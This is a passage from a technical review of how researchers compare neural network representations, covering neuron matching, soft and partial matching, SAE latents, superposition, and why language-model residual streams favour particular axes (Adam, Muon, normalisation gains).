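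*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from training, not from cosine similarity itself. If item vectors must have length 1 during training, the coordinates can't be rescaled freely, because rescaling would change the lengths. Normalising after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scales have already affected the directions. The argument holds for most sets of items, but the proof overlooks some exceptions. For example, rescaling the two coordinates can move items at (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) to (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.87, 0.5). Both still have length 1, but their cosine changes from 0 to −0.5. With enough items in varied directions, no such rescaling is possible.

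The same freedom exists wherever a linear layer reads activations directly. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied an invertible linear transformation to the last hidden layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits and undid it in the output weights. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two inputs' activations changed by 0.13 on average, and about 16% of each input's ten nearest neighbours were replaced. A transformer's residual stream has less of this freedom because of its normalisation.

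## Similarity measures that match neuron to neuron

To find out whether two networks share individual neurons, and not only a common geometry, a researcher needs a measure whose value changes under rotation but not when the neurons are reordered. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) notes that the order is arbitrary, since reordering a layer's neurons, along with the weights attached to them, gives an equivalent network. Matching measures therefore search for the relabelling that makes the neurons of two layers most alike.

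### One-to-one matching

Each column of X and Y holds one neuron's values across the inputs. If both layers have p neurons, the one-to-one matching distance is the smallest value of ‖X − YP‖ over all p × p permutation matrices P. Procrustes distance minimises the same quantity over all rotations and reflections, which include the permutations, so it is never larger.

Researchers often report a matching score instead, which is the average correlation between paired neurons under the best pairing π:

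matching score = max over π of (1/p) Σᵢ corr(xᵢ, y_π(i))

If every column has mean 0 and length 1, then ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² = 2 − 2 corr(xᵢ, yⱼ), so the pairing with the smallest distance also has the highest score.

In the two-neuron example, the first rotated coordinate is (x1 + x2)/√2. Its dot product with neuron 1 is 8/√2 and the two lengths are √8 and √5, so their correlation is 0.89. The others follow in the same way:

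| | Rotated coordinate 1 | Rotated coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The best pairing keeps the original order and gives a matching score of (0.89 + 0.45)/2, or about 0.67, whereas CKA is 1. Halving neuron 1 instead leaves the matching score at 1, because correlation does not depend on a neuron's scale, but lowers CKA to 0.86. The matching score is unchanged by permuting neurons, scaling them by positive factors, or adding constants to them. The first two are exactly the symmetries of a ReLU layer.

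Finding the best pairing is an assignment problem, which can be solved efficiently without trying every ordering (even 20 neurons have about 2.4 quintillion). Suppose each neuron can be split among several partners, with a fraction Pᵢⱼ of neuron i matched to neuron j, and every row and column of P sums to 1. The weighted sum of squared distances, Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖², is linear in these fractions, so it has a minimum at a corner of the set of allowed matrices. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, these corners are exactly the permutation matrices. Allowing split matches therefore makes the problem easier to solve without changing the minimum.

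### Semi-matching and wide layers

One-to-one matching can force bad pairs. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that uses six filters to represent faces and another that uses five. Five of the six find good partners, and the sixth has to take an almost unrelated filter. Semi-matching avoids this by letting several neurons share a partner:

semi-matching score from X to Y = (1/p₁) Σᵢ maxⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

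This score is not symmetric, because every neuron in X is matched to a neuron in Y, but neurons in Y can go unmatched. It also favours wide layers. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, give an example with layers X and Y of three neurons each, and a layer Z that contains copies of all six. The semi-matching score from X to Y is 0, but the scores from X to Z and from Y to Z are both 1. One-to-one matching that leaves the surplus neurons in Z unmatched produces the same scores.

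*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a stricter rule that counts a pair only if each neuron is the other's closest match. The pairing is therefore symmetric, but the rule selects reliable pairs rather than scoring the whole layer.

### Soft matching

Khosla and Williams extend one-to-one matching to layers of different widths by letting neurons divide. Each neuron in X has a mass of 1/p₁ to send, and each neuron in Y has room for 1/p₂. The squared soft matching distance is the cheapest way to move everything:

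d² = min over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²

The entries of P can't be negative, its rows sum to 1/p₁ and its columns sum to 1/p₂. Finding the best P is an optimal transport problem, like working out how to move goods from suppliers to receivers at the lowest cost. When the widths are equal (p₁ = p₂ = p), the soft matching distance is the one-to-one matching distance divided by √p. In the example, the one-to-one distance is 2.42, so the soft matching distance is 1.71. Maximising correlation instead of minimising squared distance gives the soft matching score.

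In the example with layers X and Z, each neuron in X has a mass of 1/3, but its copy in Z can receive only 1/6. The other half of the mass must go to neurons unrelated to X, so the score is 0.5 in both directions.

The soft matching distance is a Wasserstein distance, a standard distance between probability distributions, so it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. It is zero when the two layers contain the same neurons in the same proportions. Duplicating every neuron in a layer therefore leaves the distance unchanged, but duplicating only some of them changes it.

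*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses a different formula for its soft matching score. It first combines one layer's neurons according to P, then correlates the combinations with the other layer's neurons. This gives the same result when the layers have equal widths, but the score is no longer symmetric when the widths differ. Predicting Z from X still gives 0.5, but predicting X from Z gives at least 0.71, because each combination mixes the correct neuron with unrelated ones.

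### Leaving neurons unmatched

Soft matching still requires every neuron to be matched, including neurons that are pure noise. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) relax this requirement in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* by moving only a fraction s of the total mass. They choose s by plotting the transport cost against the unmatched fraction and finding the sharpest bend in the curve.

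Kapoor and colleagues tested this on a simulated reference layer of 100 neurons. One candidate layer had counterparts of all 100 plus 60 noise neurons, and the other had 100 neurons, of which 80 matched. Soft matching scored the second candidate higher (0.415, against 0.339 for the first), while partial matching scored the first higher (0.715, against 0.645 for the second). They also compared two image networks with different initial weights. Removing the neurons that partial matching left unmatched improved the alignment almost as much as a far slower search that removes neurons one at a time and solves the matching problem again each time.

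The partial version doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, X might share half its neurons with Y, and Y might share its other half with Z. With s = 0.5, the distances from X to Y and from Y to Z are both zero, even if X and Z share no neurons.

| Method | Allowed widths | Symmetric? | True distance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | Equal | Yes | Yes, in its distance form |
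| Semi-matching | Any | No | No |
| Soft matching | Any | Yes | Yes, in its distance form |
| Partial soft matching | Any | Yes | No |

### What matching finds in trained networks

Li and colleagues trained four copies of a network similar to AlexNet, an early image classifier, from different initial weights. They then looked for each neuron's best match in another copy. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of neurons had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. A correlation of 0.5 is a loose standard, since it means one neuron explains only a quarter of the other's variance.

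They also predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the first layer, which has 96 channels, an average of 4.7 channels were enough for a fairly accurate prediction. In the second, which has 256, an average of 2.5 predicted nearly as well as all 256. Many neurons that had no one-to-one match therefore corresponded to a small group of neurons in the other network. In the three later layers, predictions were poor even without the penalty.

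*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) found that layers near the output were similar as a whole, but almost no single neurons or small groups of neurons matched across networks.

Khosla and Williams found that neurons in different networks match more closely than they would if the axes were arbitrary. They randomly rotated AlexNet's 64 first-layer filters, and the filters' clear edge patterns largely disappeared. Rotating the activations before the ReLU in this way doesn't change CKA or Procrustes distance, but it does change soft matching scores. When they gradually rotated one trained network's axes, its soft matching score with another network also fell, even when the other network had a different architecture or training set.

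Their last experiment compared four image classifiers with fMRI recordings of three visual pathways in four people. Linear regression gave every pairing of classifier and pathway a similar score. Soft matching gave every classifier its highest score on the ventral pathway, which neuroscientists associate with recognising objects. It also scored convolutional networks above transformers on that pathway. This difference between architectures is hard to interpret because the transformers' final activations come from the residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary. The transformers' lower scores may partly reflect the choice of axes.

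### The same features in different mixtures

Matching can also understate agreement when neurons are polysemantic. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) consider two networks whose activations mix the same features, Y_a = ZA_a and Y_b = ZA_b. Each column of Z holds one feature's values across the inputs, and each column of A_a or A_b holds one neuron's mixing weights. If the features are uncorrelated and every column has length 1, the correlation between two neurons is the dot product of their mixing weights.

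Suppose a neuron in the first network represents only feature 1, so its weights are (1, 0, 0, …). A neuron in the second network mixes n features equally. Its weights must each be 1/√n for their squares to sum to 1, so the correlation between the two neurons is

1 × 1/√n = 1/√n

For three features this is 0.58. If every neuron in the second network is such a mixture, no pairing with single-feature neurons can score above 1/√n, even though both networks use the same features.

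Matching also loses accuracy when both networks mix features to the same degree. If the neurons in one network combine features (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and those in the other combine (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, matched neurons share one of their two features. With equal weights, their correlation is only 0.5.

A rotation can cause the 1/√n loss without superposition, because it also mixes features. For example, rotating four single-feature neurons with the 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix gives four neurons that each mix all four features with weights of ±½. The matching score is then 0.5, although CKA is 1.

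In principle, the features can be recovered even from superposition. Compressed sensing theory guarantees exact recovery if few features are active at once and the mixing nearly preserves distances between such sparse patterns. Matching the recovered features, with their signs aligned, would then give a score of 1.

### Replacing neurons with SAE latents

Longon and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn many directions and reconstruct each activation from a few of them. Each direction has its own unit in the SAE, called a latent. If each latent corresponds to one feature, matching latents should reveal agreement that matching neurons misses.

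They began with small networks trained to compress and reconstruct 64 artificial features, each active 10% of the time. They trained two networks from different initial weights at each of three widths: 8, 16 and 32 neurons. The two networks in each pair arranged their shared features differently, and almost no neuron's mixing weights correlated above 0.5 with those of any neuron in the other network. They then trained a separate SAE with 64 latents on each network.

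Replacing neurons with latents raised the soft matching score considerably at 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it at 8. Longon and colleagues suspect that the two 8-neuron networks shared too few features. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all 64 features, and the score approached 1. Having more and sparser units might raise the score by itself, so the researchers also matched latents from one network's trained SAE with latents from an untrained SAE applied to the other network.

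They repeated the comparison on pairs of ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 image classifiers:

| Network | Middle layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, a convolutional network | Lower with latents | Higher with latents |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | Higher with latents | Higher, by a larger amount |

The decrease in ResNet50 may mean its middle layer has little superposition, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefits. But nobody knows the true features of these networks, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE might raise the scores by constructing new representations instead of recovering the network's own.

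Linear regression gave mixed results. Predicting one network's neurons generally worked better from the other network's latents than from its neurons. Predicting latents from latents worked worse in every case except the 32-neuron networks, possibly because errors in the two SAEs add up. Using latents improved the accuracy of predicting fMRI responses from the ventral pathway by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer.

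SAEs trained on the same data can also learn different latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched the latents of such SAEs one to one. Some had close counterparts, but others were "orphans" matched to relatively unrelated latents. A low latent score can therefore come from differences between the SAEs, even if the networks have similar representations.

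The result also depends on what counts as the same latent. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) that two latents can point in the same direction without being active together, or always be active together while pointing at right angles. They match latents by optimal transport, giving each a mass proportional to its average squared activation. Soft matching is the special case where all masses are equal.

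Their method allows for latents that split. Suppose one SAE has a single latent where another has two, each equally strong and active on half of the inputs that activate the single latent. The single latent's similarity to each of the two is √½, or 0.71. One-to-one matching would pair the single latent with one of them and pair the other with an unrelated latent, whereas transport can divide the single latent's mass between the two.

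### Low matching with high CKA

A low matching score but a high CKA may mean that two networks use different axes, different mixtures of the same features, or both. It may also reflect real differences in weak neurons, because the matching score counts every neuron equally while the strongest directions dominate CKA.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that superposition affects CKA too. With many inputs and uncorrelated features of equal variance, linear CKA is approximately the cosine similarity between A_aA_aᵀ and A_bA_bᵀ, the matrices of dot products between feature directions in each network. Rotating the neurons doesn't change these matrices, but compressing the features differently does. If two networks compress the same n features into m neurons through independent random mixtures, CKA is only about m/(m + n + 1).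 For 64 features in 32 neurons, that is 0.33.

A CKA near 1 is therefore evidence against unrelated, heavily compressed mixtures, at least for the features that carry most of the variance. But low scores on both measures don't show that the features differ. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, pairs that shared only some features could score higher than pairs that shared all of them. For example, for two networks with 1,000 features each, the formula gives a CKA of about 0.22 if they share 70% of their features and both have 450 neurons, but 0.20 if they share all their features and one has only 150 neurons.

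Liu and colleagues also compared DINO and CLIP, two families of image models. For most pairs of layers, regression predicted one model's activations better from the other's SAE latents than from the other's raw activations. This is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems, because they trained each pair of SAEs jointly to reconstruct both models' activations, so each model's latents were already trained to predict the other's activations.

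Further tests can help distinguish these explanations. If the best rotation removes nearly all the difference between two layers, the networks differ mainly in their axes. Li and colleagues' sparse prediction shows whether each neuron corresponds to a few neurons in the other network or to a mixture of many. If features from separately trained SAEs match better than neurons do, and the improvement is larger than with untrained SAEs, different mixtures become a more likely explanation.

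### Matching whole networks

Comparing entire networks also requires deciding which layers correspond. Choosing the best partner for each layer separately has the same problem as semi-matching, since several layers may be matched to the same partner, leaving others unused. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) instead solves two transport problems. It first computes the soft matching cost C_ℓm between every layer ℓ of one network and every layer m of the other, then finds the layer pairing P that minimises Σ P_ℓm C_ℓm, with equal mass for every layer in a network. A layer in a shallow network can thus split its mass across several layers in a deeper one.

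Shah and Khosla scored each pairing by how well it reconstructed one network's neurons from the other's on new inputs. In six comparisons among Llama and Qwen language models, their method always scored higher than choosing the best layer separately, such as 0.558 against 0.505 for two sizes of Llama. It also tended to pair early layers with early layers and late with late. But shuffling the layer assignments lowered the scores by only 0.01 to 0.05, and the shuffled version still did better than separate choices in four of the six comparisons. Much of the gain may come from averaging over several layers rather than finding the right ones.

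A rotation-invariant version also fits a rotation for each pair of layers, alternately improving the rotation and the matching. In ten comparisons between vision transformers, fitting the rotation raised the scores from 0.15–0.59 to 0.58–0.85.

We would expect this improvement for activations from the residual stream. The computation required by the basic method grows with the square of the number of layers and slightly faster than the cube of the number of neurons. Fitting rotations as well required too much computation for the language models and brain recordings, so Shah and Khosla used the rotation-invariant version only on the vision models.

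## Testing whether a layer's coordinates carry meaning

A matching score is hard to interpret on its own. If a neuron is compared with a thousand neurons in another network, the best match will correlate with it to some extent even if both layers' axes are arbitrary. Khosla and Williams therefore rotated one network's axes and computed the score again for comparison. The same method works for any measurement that depends on the axes.

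### The rotation test

Researchers first take the measurement in the native basis. They then multiply the activation matrix X by a random rotation Q, repeat the measurement on XQ, and average the results over several choices of Q. Rotation preserves all distances and angles between inputs, so any difference between the two results must come from the axes. If there is no difference, the native axes are arbitrary for that measurement. Researchers can also repeat the measurement on the best axes an optimisation procedure can find, which shows how much the native axes could be improved on.

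Suppose the score is the highest correlation between any single neuron and a given property of the inputs. In the two-neuron example, a property with the values (0, 1, 0, −1) matches neuron 2 exactly, so it scores 1 on the native axes and 0.45 after the 45-degree rotation. The property (2, 1, −2, −1) is the sum of the two neurons, and it scores 0.89 on the native axes and 1 on the rotated ones. A fair test needs many properties, because some can score higher on the native axes and others on rotated ones.

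Researchers can also apply a rotation gradually. Every rotation turns a set of mutually perpendicular planes, each by its own angle. Multiplying every angle by a fraction α gives no rotation at α = 0 and the full rotation at α = 1. If the native axes are special, the score should fall steadily as α grows.

The test can support two claims. The first is that axes recur, meaning that separately trained networks, or a network and a brain, have units with similar responses. The second is that axes correspond to properties people can name, such as the grammatical number of a noun. Neither claim implies the other, because two networks could share axes that match no property people can name, or each could have interpretable axes for different properties.

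### Networks for vision and hearing

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that most strongly activated random combinations of neurons. They found the random combinations just as meaningful. Bau and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2017. They checked units against labelled visual concepts and found that rotating a layer reduced the number of units that matched a concept. Their test is stricter, because people can find a common theme in many small sets of similar images.

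Brown and colleagues tested whether a trained network depends on its particular coordinate axes. They took a convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy, randomly rotated the first layer's values just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then did the same to each later layer in turn. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as it did when they left the same layers at random initial weights. Rotating a single layer also raised the error, especially in deeper layers. This fits the fact that a ReLU doesn't commute with rotation.

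Separate training runs did not learn the same axes. Brown and colleagues paired the neurons of two networks and summed the pairs' covariances. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed this score. In all but the narrowest networks, the score was higher for two untrained networks than for two trained ones. A network therefore depends on the axes it has learned, but many different sets of axes can work equally well.

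These results don't contradict Khosla and Williams, because the baselines differ. An untrained network differs from a trained one in both its responses and its axes, while a rotated copy of a trained network differs from the original only in its axes. Two trained networks can therefore agree less than two untrained ones and still agree more than they would after a rotation.

Brown and colleagues also found an easy way to make networks share axes. They trained one network, copied its early blocks into a second network, froze them, and trained the second network's remaining blocks from new random weights. Freezing just two blocks raised the matching score considerably in both a convolutional network with residual connections and a vision transformer. In the convolutional networks, sharing blocks also reduced the accuracy lost when the first part of one network fed directly into the last part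 of the other. The residual stream can apparently pass on a basis that the first blocks establish.

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) looked for recurring axes in sensory systems. They found that axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between networks and the brain systems for the same sense. They also report that a code on the native basis uses fewer active neurons, needs less wiring to later stages and generalises better under biologically realistic constraints.

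Some of the same researchers tested whether the choice of axes affects performance. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 while pushing one layer's soft matching score with a reference network up or down. For every layer, the networks that moved towards the reference were more accurate than those that moved away, and the difference was larger for deeper layers. However, soft matching also depends on a representation's geometry, so lowering the score can push a network away from a useful geometry as well as from useful axes. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the axes.

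### Twelve language models

The residual stream of a language model is a harder case because the architecture gives its coordinates almost no special role. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) applied the rotation test to the residual streams of 12 models from six families (GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2, Gemma-3, Qwen-3, Pythia and Mamba). Mamba has a similar running vector, although it is not a transformer. The models have 124 million to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

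De Varda and colleagues used a form of semi-matching. For each unit of a target, they found the model coordinate with the highest absolute correlation on one set of inputs, then measured that pair's correlation on new inputs. Scoring the pairs on new inputs matters because the highest of a thousand correlations is partly due to chance.

De Varda and colleagues first compared Pythia-160M with the 11 other language models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed, using 627 sentences. A full random rotation lowered the average score from 0.27 on the native axes to 0.25, a difference of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and it lowered the score for all 12 pairs. The two Pythia-160M models had the highest score, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it lowered the others.

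De Varda and colleagues then used brain recordings from two fMRI experiments in which people read the same sentences. They matched each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) in the most language-selective parts of the cortex to a model coordinate. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment (a 17% drop) and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other (27%). The score fell for all 12 models in both experiments. The correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy.

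The remaining five targets were linguistic properties. Three contrasted correct expressions with incorrect ones, using endings on invented words, 12 kinds of grammatical construction, and category statements such as "caterpillars, and other insects" against "caterpillars, and other gems". The other two were people's ratings of how strongly words evoke each of six senses and of the words' emotional character.

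| Property | Native score minus rotated score | Models with a positive difference | Score after the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The best rotation beat the native basis for every model and every target. De Varda and colleagues describe the difference as large when the targets were other models or linguistic properties, and smaller when the target was the brain. With all language-responsive voxels included, the brain scores for random, native and best axes were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in one experiment, and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the other. The native basis scored about a third of the way from random to best in both. De Varda and colleagues note that it is much closer to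 the best in vision networks and sensory cortex.

For a single property, searching for the best rotation amounts to searching for the direction that correlates best with it, which is what a linear probe does. The native basis scores lower because the best single coordinate predicts the property less well than the best weighted sum of coordinates. De Varda and colleagues checked whether giving each property its own rotation made the comparison unfair. They fitted a single rotation to all the linguistic properties together and got nearly the same scores. This is unsurprising, since each model has hundreds of coordinates or more, enough to give each of the 23 labels and ratings its own axis.

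De Varda and colleagues also trained linear readouts of the linguistic properties and used kurtosis to measure how evenly the weights were spread over the coordinates. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are far larger than the rest. In every model, the weights were more concentrated in a few coordinates on the native axes than on randomly rotated ones.

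### Reading a small, consistent difference

The difference is unlikely to be chance, because if each sign were a coin toss, all 12 comparisons would agree only about once in 2,000 tries. But the 12 pairs of language models all include Pythia-160M, so an oddity of that model could affect every pair. The results for brains and linguistic properties don't have this weakness. The difference was also positive at each of four depths for all eight targets, and significant in 28 of the 32 cases.

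The effect is consistent but small. Scores of 0.27 and 0.25 mean that one unit explains roughly 7% and 6% of the other's variance, so describing a residual-stream coordinate by its best match in another model leaves out more than 90% of its variance. The result rules out that these axes are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that a single coordinate describes anything well.

Rogue dimensions could produce part of the difference. Suppose a layer has 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates, one with a variance of 1,000 and the rest with a variance of 1. A random rotation spreads the outlier over all the new coordinates, and the outlier then supplies, on average, half of each one's variance. This lowers a typical coordinate's correlation with anything unrelated to the outlier by about 30%. The best match would lose less, because some of the new coordinates happen to contain little of the outlier. But the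 score would still fall after rotation, even if the other 999 axes were arbitrary.

De Varda and colleagues excluded the first token of each sentence, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because these had enormous activations that inflated the results. They did not repeat the analysis with the outlier coordinates removed, though one of their controls shows that a dominant direction can affect the comparison. When they matched coordinates by signed instead of absolute correlation, the difference in one of the two brain experiments became marginal, which they traced to a direction shared by all the coordinates in the late layers of the largest GPT-2. The readout result is harder to attribute to outliers, because they put all coordinates on the same scale before fitting the weights.

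The difference also grew with training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at 29 points during training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the average difference between native and rotated scores was 0.003, not significantly above zero. By the end it was 0.014, and the largest increase came after about 60 billion tokens. In the two largest sizes, the matching scores themselves rose, fell and partly recovered, while RSA, which ignores rotation, kept rising, so the models' geometries were becoming more alike even while their individual coordinates matched less well.

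*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) seems to contradict all this. It concludes that the residual-stream bases of models with different seeds are related by a rotation that is close to uniformly random. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model failed completely on another, but after a single fitted rotation it explained 85% to 99% of the variance in Pythia-70m. The fitted rotation also passed two tests of randomness. Its distance from the identity matrix was within 0.1% of √(2d), where d is the number of coordinates, and its eigenvalues had the distribution expected of a random rotation.

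Neither test can detect axes that the two models share in a different order. The squared distance from the identity is 2d minus twice the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation, that sum is close to zero. If R only reorders the coordinates, the sum is the number of coordinates that keep their place, which averages one for a random ordering. With 512 coordinates, the distance is about 32 in both cases. The eigenvalues of a large random permutation are also spread almost evenly around the unit circle, like those of a random rotation. De Varda and colleagues' method searches for each coordinate's best partner at any position, so it can find shared axes that these tests miss. Their scores are low enough that a random rotation is still a fair first approximation.

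### Moving the basis by changing the activation function

For layers with an elementwise nonlinearity, Bird provides the most direct evidence of what causes a privileged basis. His spotlight resonance method rotates a narrow cone through a full circle in the plane of two privileged axes and counts the activation vectors inside it at each angle. If activations cluster around the axes, the count rises and falls as the cone passes them; otherwise it stays roughly level.

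Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them, with activation functions that act along directions he had chosen. In one example, a layer of 24 neurons had 48 such directions. Before training, the count of activations inside a cone reaching about 26 degrees from its centre was low in every direction. After training, the count peaked at the chosen directions. It did not peak at the neurons' own axes unless those were among the chosen directions.

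He also removed other possible causes by training the networks with plain gradient descent with momentum, initial weights with no preferred direction, and no normalisation. There was no activation function between the encoder and the layer he measured, so clipping could not have created the clusters. Training had shaped the weights to place activations near the directions along which the next step would act. In some planes up to about 90% of the activations fell inside the cone, but in many others almost none did, so the clustering involved only some of the available axes.

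### The optimizer

The residual stream has no activation function, so its privileged basis needs another explanation. Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as far as weights with large ones.

This makes the result depend on the axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (2, 1). On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size, so the step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.12, −0.71) and the step becomes proportional to (1, −1). In the original axes, that step is (1.41, 0), which points in a different direction from (1, 1). Plain gradient descent would have moved along (2, 1) in both cases.

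In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues computed the kurtosis across the coordinates of a single token's activation vector. If a vector points in a random direction in a high-dimensional space, its coordinates are almost normally distributed, so their kurtosis should be close to 3. In their 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was far higher, but randomly rotating the same activations brought it down to almost exactly 3. They attributed the high kurtosis to the Adam optimizer after ruling out other causes.

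They first suspected LayerNorm, but replacing it with a version that treats all axes alike did not lower the kurtosis. They then suspected the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which might make it useful to keep large and small values in separate coordinates. But rotating all the weights of the trained model barely changed its loss.

They then trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the blocks, so the blocks' weights and the stream used different axes. Extreme values appeared on the blocks' axes, but the kurtosis on the stream's axes was 3. When every block had its own rotation, only small effects appeared on any axes. Both kinds of model performed as well as an ordinary one. The privileged basis therefore follows the axes on which the weights are stored, which are also the axes Adam uses, and a model can perform well without it.

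Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, carried out the test that Elhage and colleagues had left open. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. With Adam, the kurtosis ended more than 100 above that of a normal distribution, while with gradient descent it stayed at the normal distribution's value throughout. However, the gradient descent run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

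Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same pattern in GPT-2 models trained on web text. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which also scales each weight's step separately) and about 3 with gradient descent. The model trained with gradient descent predicted text worst, so outliers might simply be a sign of better training. To test this, they designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients with fixed orthogonal matrices before computing Adam's averages. It trains as well as Adam but produces no outliers. Combined with a change to the attention mechanism, it reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1. Rounding the weights to four bits then raised perplexity by 0.3 instead of 3,565.

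If the residual stream favours its native axes because Adam scales each weight's update separately, an optimizer that doesn't do this should weaken the preference. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes one such optimizer, Muon, which was used to train the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2. Muon multiplies the averaged gradient matrix M by (MMᵀ)^(−1/2). If we rotate the gradient to RM, the step becomes (RMMᵀRᵀ)^(−1/2)RM = R(MMᵀ)^(−1/2)M. The step rotates with the gradient, so Muon doesn't favour any axes. But developers usually still train the word vectors with Adam, and these write directly to the residual stream, so some preference for the native axes may survive.

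Kurtosis mainly measures outliers. If one of d coordinates is far larger than the rest, the kurtosis is about d, regardless of the other values. These experiments therefore explain why rogue dimensions lie along axes, but not necessarily why the remaining coordinates have recurring responses.

### Normalisation gains

Normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, called a gain. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists these gains among the things that stop neighbouring weights from absorbing a rotation of the residual stream. Multiplying coordinates by different factors doesn't commute with rotation.

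Merging the gains into the weight matrices that follow them removes this obstacle in a trained model. During training, each axis has its own gain as a separate parameter, so the gains could help single out the native basis, but they aren't necessary for it. Elhage and colleagues used a single gain for all coordinates in their modified LayerNorm, as Kaul and colleagues did in some of their models, and the outliers still appeared.

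### When an optimal code fixes each neuron's tuning

An activation function or optimizer can single out a set of axes without determining what each axis represents. Two recent theories address when a task fully determines what each axis represents.

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, consider neurons whose activity can't be negative, like the output of a ReLU or the firing rate of a brain cell. If the task and the penalty on activity determine the dot products between the neurons' responses to each pair of inputs, the possible codes are all rotations of one another. But a rotation is allowed only if it makes no activity negative.

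Sometimes the only allowed rotations are permutations. The simplest case is a layer in which each neuron is the only active one for some input. When only neuron i is active, rotating the layer's activations gives a positive multiple of the rotation matrix's ith column, so no column can have negative entries. The columns are also at right angles to each other, which for nonnegative columns means that no two are nonzero in the same row. Since the matrix has as many rows as columns, each column has exactly one nonzero entry. The matrix therefore only reorders the neurons, and every optimal network contains the same ones.

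If two neurons are always active together, their activity can be rotated more freely. Suppose it always lies between 20 and 70 degrees in the plane whose axes are the two neurons' activities. Rotating all the points by up to 20 degrees in either direction keeps both values nonnegative, so many pairs of response patterns are equally good.

Dorrell and colleagues give a more general condition under which no rotation except a permutation keeps all activity nonnegative. The condition holds when the region spanned by the activations contains an ellipsoid that is centred on the average activity and just reaches zero for each neuron, and the region and ellipsoid meet only in a restricted way along the axes. They prove that this condition is sufficient and conjecture that it is also necessary. They apply it to grid cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is at any point of a regular lattice,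 and find that two groups of these cells have uniquely determined responses unless one lattice's frequency is close to a whole-number multiple of the other's.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, compare two networks instead. They call two layers weakly aligned if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns one layer's values before the nonlinearity into the other's. Strong alignment means that each neuron corresponds to a single neuron in the other network, up to scale for ReLU networks. They first prove that weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, if the task uses all of that layer's neurons.

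The proof for ReLU networks uses the creases that neurons leave in the next layer's values, where a neuron's input crosses zero and its output changes slope. An affine map can't add or remove a crease. If both layers are weakly aligned, the two networks must therefore have the same creases, and each crease identifies one neuron's axis. A neuron leaves a usable crease only if its input is positive for some examples and negative for others, and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight.

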